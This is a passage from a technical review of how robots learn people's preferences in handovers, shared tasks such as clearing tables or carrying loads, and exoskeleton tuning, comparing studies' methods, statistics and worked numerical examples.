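Together, these results are better than guessing, although for any one setting guessing would do this well about 7% of the time. The study did not compare the robot with one that used fixed settings. If nine of the 12 people preferred the same distance, a robot that always used that distance would also match nine of them. On average, at least two settings matched the person's stated preference after 21 handovers, or about seven minutes.

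The median score was 10.6% higher with the learned option than in the other handovers. Part of that difference arises because the robot settles on options that have already scored well. The score was 4.6% higher on average with the settings people said they preferred, but this difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

The indicators were wrong about at least two people. One woman forced herself to concentrate and moved the same way every time, so the robot learned only from its own energy use. One man looked away more and started later when he found the robot's movements predictable, and the score counted both as discomfort.

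The robot was less settled on duration than on any other setting, and Lagomarsino and colleagues infer that speed is less relevant to its choices. But Gupte and colleagues' participants noticed speed more than anything else, so the score may not fully reflect how much speed matters to people. One possible reason is that $\tau$ divides the time before the person starts moving by the duration of the handover. Someone who starts moving after 2.5 seconds gets a $\tau$ of 0.5 in a five-second handover and 0.31 in an eight-second one, so the slower handover gets the better cognitive score for the same reaction.

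### Does sparing people effort displease them?

Lagomarsino and colleagues call a robot altruistic if it minimises only the person's effort. They argue that such a robot may make long, awkward movements to put the object in the ideal place, which make people uncomfortable and less sure of their safety. Minimising the robot's energy use as well is supposed to prevent this.

They did not test an altruistic robot, and they leave that comparison to later work. Their questionnaire gives the argument some indirect support. When people weighted the three parts of the score, they gave on average 26% to their own physical effort, 33% to the cognitive part and 41% to the robot's part. Saving effort was therefore not their main concern, at least among healthy young people lifting a mug. However, the questionnaire described the robot's part as "the appropriateness and fluency of robot motion", and people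 can want fluent motion without caring how much energy the robot uses.

Energy is also a poor measure of slowness. An arm holding a mug in place uses no energy under this formula, because its joint speeds are zero. The work of lifting the mug along a given path is the same at any speed. The energy part therefore discourages detours and hard acceleration, which may look awkward, but hardly discourages slow movement. A robot that maximises coefficiency could still have a reward gap, because it would give up some of the person's comfort to save energy that the person may not care about.

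Gupte and colleagues' results are better evidence that people will accept some effort for other benefits. Most of their participants brought the handover closer but did not let the robot come very close, even though that would have saved them some reaching. Gupte and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people preferred handover poses learned from human examples to planned poses that were more efficient on objective measures.

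Lagomarsino and colleagues could partly test the argument with their existing data. They could find which of the 12 handovers had the best physical score for each person, then check whether those handovers matched people's stated preferences less often than the learned ones did. To test the extreme case, they would need to add slower and more roundabout movements.

### Choosing candidates to rank

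In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) have the person rank several handovers. Like Bajcsy and colleagues, they treat the person's reward as a weighted sum of features. They assume people rank by repeated noisily rational choice, picking a favorite from all the candidates, then from the rest, and so on. In the invented spoon example, a person with $w = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ puts the moderate trajectory first 86.7% of the time, and then prefers the slow one to the fast one 88.1% of the time. The probability of ranking them moderate, slow, fast is the product, 76%.

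One existing method chooses which candidates to show by maximising information gain. It looks for candidates that the robot cannot rank but the person probably can. The robot cannot rank candidates that all have the same reward under its current estimate. Suppose handovers have two features, the person cares only about the first, and the best possible handover is worth 1. A robot that has nearly worked this out will show handovers that differ in the second feature and are all worth about 0. They look very different, but none is good, so the person may think the robot has learned nothing.

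Another method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the features. After each ranking, it moves the centre towards the candidates the person liked and widens the distribution in promising directions. The candidates improve, but many fall near the centre and look alike, so people rank them less reliably.

Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG (IG stands for information gain), draws many candidates from the same distribution. It groups them into one cluster for each option the person will rank, then shows the person the centre of each cluster. Suppose only speed varies, with an average of 0.40 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s. If three speeds are drawn at random, neighbouring speeds are 0.085 m/s apart on average and sometimes almost identical. The three cluster centres are at about 0.28, 0.40 and 0.52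 m/s, so the person compares speeds that are clearly different but still within the range they have favoured so far.

In simulation, 100 simulated people each ranked four candidates 30 times. The table shows averages over the whole session. Accuracy is how closely the direction of the learned weights matches that of the true weights (1 is a perfect match), and quality is the true reward of the candidates shown.

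| Method | Accuracy, 4 features | Quality, 4 features | Accuracy, 32 features | Quality, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

CMA-ES-IG shows the best candidates in both cases, but it learns the weights most accurately only when there are many features. With 32 features, it chooses candidates in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain takes more than 6 seconds.

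### Fourteen people teach a real arm

Dennler and colleagues then asked 14 people aged 19 to 32 to teach a Jaco arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon. They also taught Blossom, a small social robot, to make happy, sad and angry gestures. The arm's candidate movements came from 1,000 sampled handovers, each of which a neural network had compressed to four features. Participants ranked three candidates at a time and could save a favourite or ask to see the robot's best guess. Each person used all three methods with each robot.

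| Method | Robot seemed to adapt | Easy to teach | Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than CMA-ES and information gain on adaptation and overall rank. People found it significantly easier than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. Dennler and colleagues take this as evidence that distinct candidates make ranking easy. If so, information gain should also have been easier than CMA-ES, but that difference was not significant.

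Because the sample was small, they pooled the handovers with the gestures and reported no separate result for handovers. (The main text gives the first two scales as 0 to 8, but the appendix gives 1 to 7.) The questions were also about the teaching, not the handover it produced. People preferred to teach with CMA-ES-IG, but the study does not show that they ended up with handovers that suited them better. A recognition test like Gupte and colleagues' would have given some evidence on whether they did.

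Every handover lasted nine seconds, so people could teach the arm to slow down at one point and speed up at another, but not to finish sooner. Many of Gupte and colleagues' participants would probably have asked for a faster handover.

### What it takes to ask

Gupte and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people instead chose a handover robot's settings themselves, using sliders, and said they needed an easier way. People's stated preferences can also conflict with their experience. One participant in Lagomarsino and colleagues' study complained that the robot did not make the mug easier to grasp, although it had arrived at the settings he said he preferred.

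To rank handovers, people only need to recognise what they like. Ranking three handovers gives three pairwise comparisons, which would take six handovers if each pair were shown separately. But a ranking doesn't include reasons, so if someone puts a handover last, the robot needs further rankings to learn whether they disliked its height or its angle. Rankings also don't show how strong a preference is, but this matters less for handovers than for feeding, because satisfying a handover preference sacrifices little task reward.

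Gupte and colleagues' tuning took 10 to 12 minutes and about 40 handovers. With Dennler and colleagues' nine-second handovers, 30 rankings of three handovers each would take 13.5 minutes, plus the time the arm needs to go back for the next object. Preferences may also depend on the object, in which case the person would have to repeat some of the tuning or ranking for a knife or a full cup.

Participants did not seem to mind Gupte and colleagues' tuning procedure much. They rated its workload at 2.7 out of 7, and 26 of the 30 said they might use it again. Two found it repetitive, and one felt the robot did not respond to their feedback. A few were startled when the arm moved too fast or came too close, which is hard to avoid when the first comparison includes both ends of the range.

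The process of learning preferences can also change what people think of the robot without changing the handover. Dennler and colleagues' participants thought the robot adapted least with information gain, although that method learned most accurately in simulations with four features. Participants could see only the candidates, which did not get better. In Gupte and colleagues' study, by contrast, the delays between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next became significantly shorter after tuning, but people whose delays shrank more did not report a more fluent handover. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone had done about 40 more handovers by then.

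### Feeling safe and being safe

*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) defines perceived physical safety as a person's own assessment of their safety around a robot, which depends on trust, comfort, experience and mood. It also varies with the setting, since people may let a caregiving robot come closer than a delivery robot. Measured safety concerns injury, and according to *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), engineers estimate it from the robot's speed and effective mass at the point of contact. Several studies also find that speed correlates strongly with how dangerous a robot seems, so speed is relevant to both kinds of safety.

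Perceived safety can fall while comfort stays about the same. In *Intent-Handover*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2025) built a robot that follows two rules when handing over an object. It leaves free the part the person will want to hold, such as the handle of a pair of scissors, and it keeps its gripper away from the person's hand. Thirty people tried the robot with each rule switched off in turn, and with both off.

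| Average rating out of 7 | Perceived safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Gripper may come close to the hand | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Neither rule | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people adjusted their hands to stay comfortable but still saw a risk of collision. A preference reward that counted only comfort would miss most of this. The robot's choice of where to grip the object mainly affected trust. When the robot ignored which part the person needed, ratings of its competence fell from 5.8 to 5.0. The study does not report how often the gripper touched anyone, so it does not show whether people were in more danger when they felt less safe.

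In *R2HandoverSim*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of safety for four handover methods. In simulation, they counted how often the robot touched a motionless model of a hand. Thirty people then took objects from a real robot arm and rated each method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Simulated success | Simulated contact with the hand | Real success | Comfort | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
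| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 6.3% | 73.3% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 6.6% | 63.3% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 10.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 3.6% | 56.7% | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Contact-Handover touched the simulated hand least often, yet people felt least safe with it. On the real arm, sensor errors led the robot to grip objects where people wanted to hold them, and some objects slipped.

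Zhang and colleagues conclude that success in simulation does not reliably predict how people will rate a handover. Success on the real arm fits the ratings much better. It ranks the methods in the same order as comfort and perceived safety do, although with only four methods this could be a coincidence. They also propose that blocked grips in simulation, where the robot's fingers cover the part the person needs to hold, predict people's ratings better. Their figures give this limited support, because FC-Handover blocked the grip most often in simulation but still came second for comfort and perceived safety.

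These robots had to choose their own grips and failed in more than a quarter of real handovers, so some of the variation in people's satisfaction probably came from whether the handover succeeded. In Gupte and colleagues' study, failures were rare and did not change how safe people felt.

A robot can also seem safer than it is. Participants in Calvert and colleagues' study rated the slow robot arm about 6.5 out of 7 for safety, but this rating doesn't measure how hard the arm would press on a trapped hand, so a handover robot also needs force limits (see the section on bed bathing).

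## Dividing the work when a person and a robot share a task

In a handover, the robot brings the object and the person takes it. When they clear a table or carry a wardrobe together, somebody has to decide who does which part, and the person may care about that as much as about speed or force. They may want to handle the glasses themselves, go round the left side of the sofa, or do less of the lifting. Nanavati and colleagues' home user showed a similar preference when he chose to make the last movement of the fork to his mouth himself. A task reward for cleared tables and delivered wardrobes leaves out these preferences.

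### Assistance games

The assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a well-known model for a robot that serves someone whose wishes it does not know. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced it in 2016. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) describes it as a two-player game in which the person and the robot must maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

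Unlike Qin and colleagues' feeding robot, this robot is therefore scored on the person's own reward, so any gap between what it does and what the person wants comes from what it does not know. The person gains when the robot understands them, so they might put away a wine glass first, even though the pans are nearer, to show that they want to do the glasses. The robot gains by leaving the person choices that reveal what they want.

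### A reward for each partner's share

Robots have limits of their own, such as a gripper that tends to drop smooth bowls. To include them, Zhao and colleagues propose Interactive Contribution Preference Learning (ICPL), which scores the team by a sum of three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(s, a_R, a_H, s') + R_{\text{person}}(s, a_H, s') + R_{\text{robot}}(s, a_R, s')$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. The task reward depends on both actions. The person's reward depends only on their own actions and describes which parts of the work they would rather do. The robot's reward depends only on its own actions and is low for jobs it does badly or with difficulty. The person knows all three rewards, but the robot has to learn the person's reward.

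In a hypothetical example, a person and a robot have one glass and one pan left to put away, and the task reward is the same no matter who takes which item.

| Division | Person's reward | Robot's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person takes the pan, robot takes the glass | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Person takes the glass, robot takes the pan | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The combined score is higher if the person gets the glass, although they would rather have the pan. The human reward does not include the robot's column, so by that measure the person loses 3 points. If the robot's low score for the glass reflects the risk of breaking it, the person would probably agree to the swap. If it reflects wear on a motor, the person is doing the job they like less to reduce that wear. The same question applies to Lagomarsino and colleagues' handover score, which includes the robot's energy use.

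Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the person's reward cannot cover preferences about what the robot does. This limitation is awkward for their opening example, in which someone unloading a dishwasher does not trust the robot with glassware. If the two must unload every glass between them, wanting to handle the glasses oneself and wanting the robot not to handle them lead to the same division of work. The two preferences can lead to different outcomes if a glass can also stay in the machine.

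### Why a person's choices can mislead

The person in the example prefers the pan but takes the glass because they know the robot is bad with glasses. A robot that overlooked this would wrongly infer that they prefer the glass. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to have their actual tastes or the reverse, which would mean valuing the glass at 7 and the pan at 4. If it applies the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ and treats the choice as only a preference between two objects, it becomes 95% sure that the person prefers the glass.

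Zhao and colleagues' robot assumes instead that the person chooses what would be best for the team if the robot then did the best possible thing. Someone who prefers the pan would then take the glass 98% of the time, and someone who prefers the glass would take it almost always. The choice barely separates them, so the robot's probability stays just above 50%. (Their software uses a coarser rule, which checks only whether the action was the best one under each hypothesis. It would leave the probability at exactly 50%.)

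Keeping the person's reward separate from the robot's also helps when the robot changes. If a new gripper raises the robot's reward for the glass to 8, the person will probably take the pan, and this time the choice will reflect their own preference. A robot that had already inferred that the person likes glasses would leave them the glass instead of the pan.

This correction works only if the person knows the robot's limits. A newcomer might take the glass because they like handling glasses, and the robot would then dismiss good evidence of that preference as politeness.

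The robot can also leave the person no choice. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a dishwasher holds one cup and three bowls. The person gets 10 points for unloading the cup and 4 for a bowl, the robot gets 7 and 4, and the team gets 1 for every object. The robot does not know whether the person prefers cups or bowls. If it takes the cup first, the person can only unload bowls, and the robot learns nothing about their preference. If it takes a bowl first, the person takes the cup. Starting with a bowl lowers the robot's own reward by 3 points and raises the person's by 6, so the team earns 26 points instead of 23. These totals follow from the stated rewards, but the paper's printed totals are each one point lower.

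### Simulated partners and a five-person pilot

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of their robot. Both update their beliefs about the person as described above, and one also favours actions that give the person an informative choice at the next step. In simulation, the robot and the person cleared away three kinds of object over six rounds, and the heavy objects needed both of them at once. The robot knew the set of values that made up the person's preferences but not which value belonged to which object, so it did not have to learn how strong the preferences were, which was difficult with Qin and colleagues' method.

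Seeking information did not significantly improve performance in this task, and it made the first round worse because the robot sometimes watched instead of acting. In a second task, one partner had to act as bait for an enemy spaceship while the other shot it. The information-seeking robot consistently outperformed the other version in this task. Once one partner has moved into position as bait, the other cannot take that role, so a hasty first move does more harm.

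Results also depended on how the simulated person reasoned. Some simulated people assumed the robot would respond in the best way, some treated every robot action as equally likely, and some chose actions that would teach the robot. Zhao and colleagues' robot did well with the first two kinds. A robot designed to expect teaching did better than theirs with the third kind, even though the people's preferences came from the same range.

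Five people then played a similar game on a screen, controlling one of two simulated arms. Each person played with four robots.

| Robot | Share of the best possible reward in the last round |
|---|---|
| Learns the person's reward and seeks information | 86% |
| Learns the person's reward | 72% |
| Learns one reward for the whole team | 62% |
| Expects the person to teach | 48% |

Five people are too few for statistical tests, and Zhao and colleagues ran none. The last robot was also at a disadvantage because its method assumes the person sees the robot's action before choosing, but here both acted at the same time.

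### Treating the person's own work as evidence

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, start from the observation that someone busy with a task has little time to teach. Their method, PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback), learns from the person's work as well as from buttons that mark the robot's actions as acceptable or not. It uses one set of preference weights $w$ for both partners:

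$$R_{\text{person}} = R^{\text{goal}}_{\text{person}} + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi_{\text{person}}, \qquad R_{\text{robot}} = R^{\text{goal}}_{\text{robot}} + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi_{\text{robot}}$$

The goal terms are each partner's share of the task reward, $\phi$ lists the features of an action, and $\gamma$ sets how much preferences count relative to the goal. The first equation is meant to model the person's actions, and the second is meant to guide the robot's. Because $w$ is the same in both, anything the robot learns about $w$ from the person's actions also applies to its own actions.

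The robot converts each piece of feedback into a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones. When the person acts, the accepted set contains that action and the rejected set contains everything else they could have done at that moment. Approving a robot action accepts it and rejects the alternatives, while disapproving does the reverse. The probability of the feedback is

$$P(\text{feedback} \mid w) = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{accepted}} e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a \in \text{accepted or rejected}} e^{\beta R(a)}}$$

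where $R$ is the reward of whichever partner acted. The robot looks for the weights that make all the feedback so far most probable.

Suppose a person and a robot are making a pizza, and the robot assigns equal probability to the person valuing cheese before sauce at 2 points and not caring about the order. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both 1, someone who cares would add the cheese first 88% of the time, and someone who doesn't would do so half the time. If the person adds the cheese first, the robot's probability that they care rises to 64%. If the robot later fetches cheese when it could have fetched sauce and the person approves, it rises to 76%. Disapproval is weaker evidence. If the robot had started from even odds and fetched olives from among five ingredients, and the person had disapproved, the probability would have risen only to 53%, because the person might have wanted any of the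 other four.

PIE requires fixed roles. In Candon and colleagues' experiments, the robot passes ingredients and the person assembles the pizza, so the preferences concern the order of ingredients and how many can be on the worktop at once. PIE cannot learn that the person would rather fetch ingredients and let the robot assemble the pizza. ICPL is meant for preferences of that kind.

Using the same weights for the person and the robot also means assuming that people want the same things from the robot as from themselves. This is plausible for the order of toppings, since a robot that brings the sauce first gets in the way of someone who wants to start with cheese. The assumption would often fail for speed and force, since a person may move their own fork towards their mouth quickly and still want a robot to approach slowly.

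Candon and colleagues also assume that preferences never conflict with the goal, so a robot that satisfies them loses no task reward. Finally, they assume that each choice reflects only its immediate reward. If someone adds sauce now because they expect a long wait for the cheese, the robot would infer that they want sauce first.

### Pizzas in simulation and in the laboratory

The simulated people made ten pizzas each and pressed a button after every robot action, without mistakes. The 21 real people first made a practice pizza with a basic preference, then chose their own preference from a list. They then made three pizzas each with a Franka arm, while a small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to give feedback. The table shows the error in the learned weights and, for real people, how often a robot using those weights would have chosen a wrong action.

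| Learned from | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Wrong actions, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

The combination was significantly better in simulation. With real people, the type of feedback did not significantly affect the error ($p = 0.07$), and learning from people's actions alone would have led to slightly fewer wrong actions than the combination. Any benefit seems to come mostly from watching people work, which requires nothing extra of them.

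After the session, Candon and colleagues used recordings to learn participants' preferences. During the session, the robot chose its actions using the task reward alone, so no participant experienced a robot that had learned their preferences. Some of what participants did may also have been a response to working with a robot that ignored those preferences.

### Carrying a clothes hanger together

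When two partners hold the same object, each partly causes the other's movement. Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, studied this by having a person and a Franka arm move a clothes hanger together between three hanging points. The robot did not know which point the person was heading for (the intention) or the order in which the person liked to move the hanger across, move it down and turn it (the preference).

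The person and the robot have separate rewards. The person's reward depends on the intended goal, and the robot learns the weights of that reward after each trip, once the destination is clear. During a trip, the robot updates its beliefs about where the person is going by comparing the person's movements with those it would expect for each possible destination. The robot's own reward depends on whether it helps. It loses 1 point for an action that the person resists or that has no effect, and 0.33 for doing nothing when it could have helped.

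If a correct action loses no points, a robot that looks one step ahead should act only when it is more than 67% sure the action is correct. Where the route splits toward two equally likely destinations, acting would lose 0.5 points on average and waiting would lose 0.33, so the robot waits for the person to lead.

Van der Spaa and colleagues deal with the person's adaptation to the robot in two ways. First, the robot predicts the person's movements by assuming that the person knows its current policy and plans around it, which the researchers admit overestimates what people know. Second, the researchers delete loops from the recording before the robot learns from it. If the robot drags the hanger the wrong way and the person brings it back, the detour is removed, so the robot doesn't learn it as something the person wanted. But if the person gives in and continues from the new position, there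 is no loop to delete, and the robot learns its own mistake as the person's preference.

Something similar happened in the study. From one of the hanging points, people found it physically hard to follow the straight route that their preference implied, so they went through a different position first. The robot treated this detour as a change of preference and partly unlearned the preference it had learned.

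The 24 participants were between 19 and 77 years old, with a median age of 28. They were free to choose their own preferences, and chose nine different ones in total. Each participant made nine trips with the learning robot and nine with a copying robot, which repeated the action it had most recently observed in the same situation. The learning robot chose at least as many correct actions as the copying robot in seven of the nine trips. The copying robot did better on the third trip, the only one with the same destination as the previous trip from the same starting point.

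| The learning robot... | $p$ |
|---|---|
| made the task easier | 0.006 |
| supported where I wanted to go | 0.007 |
| earned more trust | 0.031 |
| understood my preferences | 0.035 |
| was more comfortable to work with | 0.068 |
| required less physical demand | 0.143 |

These come from 12 one-sided tests, and none would remain significant under a Bonferroni correction, which would require a $p$ below about 0.004.

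Measured effort, calculated as force added up over time, was generally higher when the robot was more active, even when it made the right moves. Van der Spaa and colleagues attributed this largely to how the robot moved between positions. People found its straight-line movements unnatural, and several wanted it to go faster. The robot had learned the order of the steps, but people also had preferences about how it moved within each step.

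### Who has to push

Joint carrying is also a common test for humanoid robots. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) reviews work on carrying and on physical assistance such as helping someone stand up. It classes nine of the approaches as reactive, where the robot responds to forces or follows the person's movements. Three others have the robot adjust to predictions about the person, and only two have it anticipate the person's movements or intent and act accordingly.

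A reactive robot requires the person to exert effort for every change of plan. Suppose a robot walks at its planned speed plus 1 m/s for every 40 N the person pushes through the load, and the person wants to walk at 0.5 m/s.

| Robot's own plan | Force the person must keep applying |
|---|---|
| Stand still until pushed | 20 N |
| Walk at 0.4 m/s in the right direction | 4 N |
| Walk at 0.4 m/s in the wrong direction | 36 N |

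On these figures, guessing saves effort on average if the robot is right more than half the time. Van der Spaa and colleagues' penalties raise that threshold to two-thirds, which makes the robot more cautious than effort alone would justify. The extra caution may be sensible, because a wrong pull on a heavy load can unbalance someone walking backwards. The researchers tried milder and harsher penalties for waiting in a simulated task where the partners move a wheel, and concluded that the best value depends partly on how careful or daring the person wants the robot to be. This is another unstated preference, and in their method the engineer has to set it.

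Forces are also an ambiguous signal. The force on a shared load includes both the person's push and any knock against a door frame, and Cardona and colleagues list separating the two as a practical difficulty. Cameras can help by showing the person's body turning before they push.

Moving smoothly can conflict with staying upright. Many humanoids rank their objectives, as Madan and colleagues' bathing robot does, and put balance first and the interaction with the person lower down. Cardona and colleagues note that strict rankings make it hard to trade comfort against speed, and that movement can change abruptly when priorities switch. A person carrying the other end of a wardrobe would feel that change as a jerk. Weighted objectives allow smoother compromises, but engineers then have to protect balance with separate hard limits.

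### Several rewards for the same motion

Even perfect recordings of a person's movements may not reveal what they want. Van der Spaa and colleagues call the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour ill-posed, because different rewards can produce the same policy.

Suppose two people each carry a table with a robot, and both keep it low. Ana worries about hitting the lamps and loses 2 points for every 10 cm of height. Ben has a sore shoulder and loses 1 point for every unit of effort, and every 10 cm of height takes him 2 units. They lose the same number of points on every route, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching these trips. It doesn't need to while the division of work stays the same. But if the robot takes on half of the weight each person has been carrying, Ben's loss falls to 1 point for every 10 cm, while Ana's stays at 2. A robot that mistook Ana for Ben might then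 lift the table into the lamps.

Van der Spaa and colleagues use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits the weights so that the model's expected features match those of the observed movements, and otherwise keeps the predicted behaviour as random as possible. This gives the robot a definite estimate but does not add the missing information about Ana and Ben. Cardona and colleagues recommend building rewards from physically meaningful features, such as effort and contact safety, and updating them when the person makes corrections during the task. Using meaningful features rules out some far-fetched explanations, but it does not settle whether a person cares about height or effort, since both are meaningful.

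The robot can tell Ana from Ben by changing the conditions. For example, it could carry more of the weight for a few steps and see whether the person still keeps the table low, much as Zhao and colleagues' robot takes a bowl first to see whether the person wants the cup. Explicit feedback could also help, because it can be about something the robot does alone. If the robot carries the table high by itself and the person objects, the reason cannot be a sore shoulder.

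## Wearable robots tuned to save the wearer's energy

An exoskeleton is a wearable robot whose motors help turn the wearer's joints, for example by pushing the foot down at the end of each step. Engineers often score these devices on how much energy the wearer saves. Unlike a score for food delivered or wardrobes carried, this task reward concerns the person's body, but it still omits other preferences the wearer may have, such as feeling steady, comfortable and in control of their own legs.

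### How the device finds a setting

In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a device tries a setting, sensors measure how the person performs with it, and an algorithm uses the result to choose the next setting. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) explain in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction* that researchers run this search on people because simulations of muscles and bones cannot yet predict how someone will respond to most robotic devices. This is mainly because the nervous system is so hard to simulate. The method needs a measurable objective and a device with adjustable settings, such as the strength and timing of its push. Researchers have tuned between two and 22 settings at once.

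To measure energy use, researchers usually have the wearer breathe through a mask that records oxygen and carbon dioxide. The reading lags behind the body. If it starts at $y_0$ and the new setting's true energy use is $x$, a standard model gives the reading after $t$ seconds as

$$y(t) = x + (y_0 - x)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, used this model with $\tau = 42$ seconds. Suppose a setting lowers someone's energy use from 4.0 to 3.6 watts per kilogram of body weight. The reading is still 3.75 after 42 seconds and reaches 3.62 after two minutes. Researchers can estimate the final value without waiting for it by fitting the curve, but breath readings are noisy and each setting still takes minutes.

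*Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology* (Kulick, 2017) describes an exoskeleton worn on one ankle that tried 32 patterns of assistance in an hour. The best patterns saved more energy than any earlier exoskeleton, including devices that helped every joint of both legs. Slade and colleagues report that optimisation improved the performance of the same laboratory hardware fourfold.

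Researchers have also used CMA-ES to tune ankle exoskeletons, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026). Dennler and colleagues adapted the same search method for handovers, but they had people rank the candidates. For the exoskeletons, the ranking comes from energy measurements, so the wearer's opinion has no effect on the result.

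### What wearers choose for themselves

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (2022), Ingraham, Remy and Rouse let 24 people without disabilities tune a pair of ankle exoskeletons while walking. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), participants touched points on a blank grid and weren't told that one axis changed the strength of the push and the other its timing. They settled on a preference in 105 seconds on average and repeated the search several times.

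| Setting | Range of preferences | Typical spread of one person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Peak torque | 7.9 to 19.4 Nm | 1.7 Nm |
| Timing of the peak, in % of the gait cycle | 54.1 to 59.2 | 1.5 |

People's preferred torques span a range almost seven times the typical spread of one person's choices, compared with about three times for timing. An exoskeleton fixed at the middle torque would be nearly 6 Nm off for the people at either end, far more than their own choices typically vary. Height and weight had no effect on these preferences, so engineers could not have used them to predict what a wearer would prefer.

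Preferences also changed with experience. New users wanted more torque as the experiment went on, and people who already knew the technology wanted more than new users did. So a setting that suits someone on the first day may provide too little torque a week later.

A wearer's preferences can also vary with walking speed and load. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) studied nine people with ankle and elbow exoskeletons and found that a person's preferences tended to be more alike at similar speeds or loads. Their model uses a person's answers at one speed to help estimate preferences at nearby speeds. With five settings tried per condition, its ankle estimates correlated at 0.72 with estimates from all the data, compared with 0.64 when they modelled each speed separately. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between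 conditions, sharing answers across conditions made the estimates worse. They analysed data they had already collected, so they have not shown that sharing answers helps to tune a device while someone is wearing it.

Some exoskeletons move the legs through a whole gait, which gives the wearer many more settings to judge. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) optimised gaits by having people compare pairs and suggest improvements, instead of by minimising a measure such as the mechanical energy needed to cover a distance. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) reports a test of six able-bodied people in the same model of exoskeleton. Some consistently preferred more statically stable gaits, in which the walker could stop at any moment without falling, while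 others preferred more dynamically stable gaits, which rely on continued movement for balance. Maximising either kind of stability for everyone would therefore go against some wearers' preferences.

### How far preferences lie from the energy optimum

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 new users a thumbstick to adjust a hip exoskeleton. The exoskeleton pushes the thigh backwards and then forwards in each stride, and users could change when each push started and peaked. Tuning took 10.9 minutes on average. Preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, or about a fifth of a second.

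The researchers compared the average choices with the timings that had minimised energy use in three earlier studies. Two of the studies each optimised one direction of push, and the third optimised both together.

| Event, in % of the stride after the heel lands | Preferred | Energy optimum, one direction at a time | Energy optimum, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward push starts | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
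| Backward push peaks | 20.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| Forward push starts | 44.2 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| Forward push peaks | 68.1 | 75.3 | 65.9 |

For three of the four events, the preferred timing lies between the two energy optima, which come from different people and devices and differ by up to 11 percentage points. The only clear difference between preferred and energy-optimal timing is at the start of the forward push, which wearers preferred later than either optimum.

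Even that difference may not reflect a true preference. The exoskeleton's initial setting pushed forward late, and participants moved the push earlier, towards the energy optima. Some explored only one side of a starting value, so they may have stopped before reaching the setting they would have liked best. Schäfer and colleagues could test this by starting participants from random settings. They could also retest participants' choices, as in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), where people made 12 comparisons and later chose between their preferred torque pattern and a slightly altered one.

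At their preferred settings, people used 16.6% less energy than with the motors applying no torque. After accounting for the device's weight, Schäfer and colleagues estimate a 13.1% saving compared with not wearing it. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that tuning by preference saved 8.6% to 13.0% in three tasks, compared with no exoskeleton, and 4.5% outdoors. Tuning by preference can therefore save energy even when nobody asks the wearer to minimise it. Neither study tuned the device for energy in the same people, so neither shows how much more they could have saved.

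Schäfer and colleagues did measure energy use close to each person's preferred setting. When they moved one timing at a time by 4% or 8% of the stride in either direction, the energy saving did not change significantly. If energy use does vary so little, a wearer can choose among these timings with almost no loss of task reward, much as a person can choose between two equally successful handovers. The evidence is limited because breath measurements are noisy and changing several timings together might affect the saving more. The researchers also fixed the peak torque at 12 Nm, so wearers could not choose between more help and more comfort.

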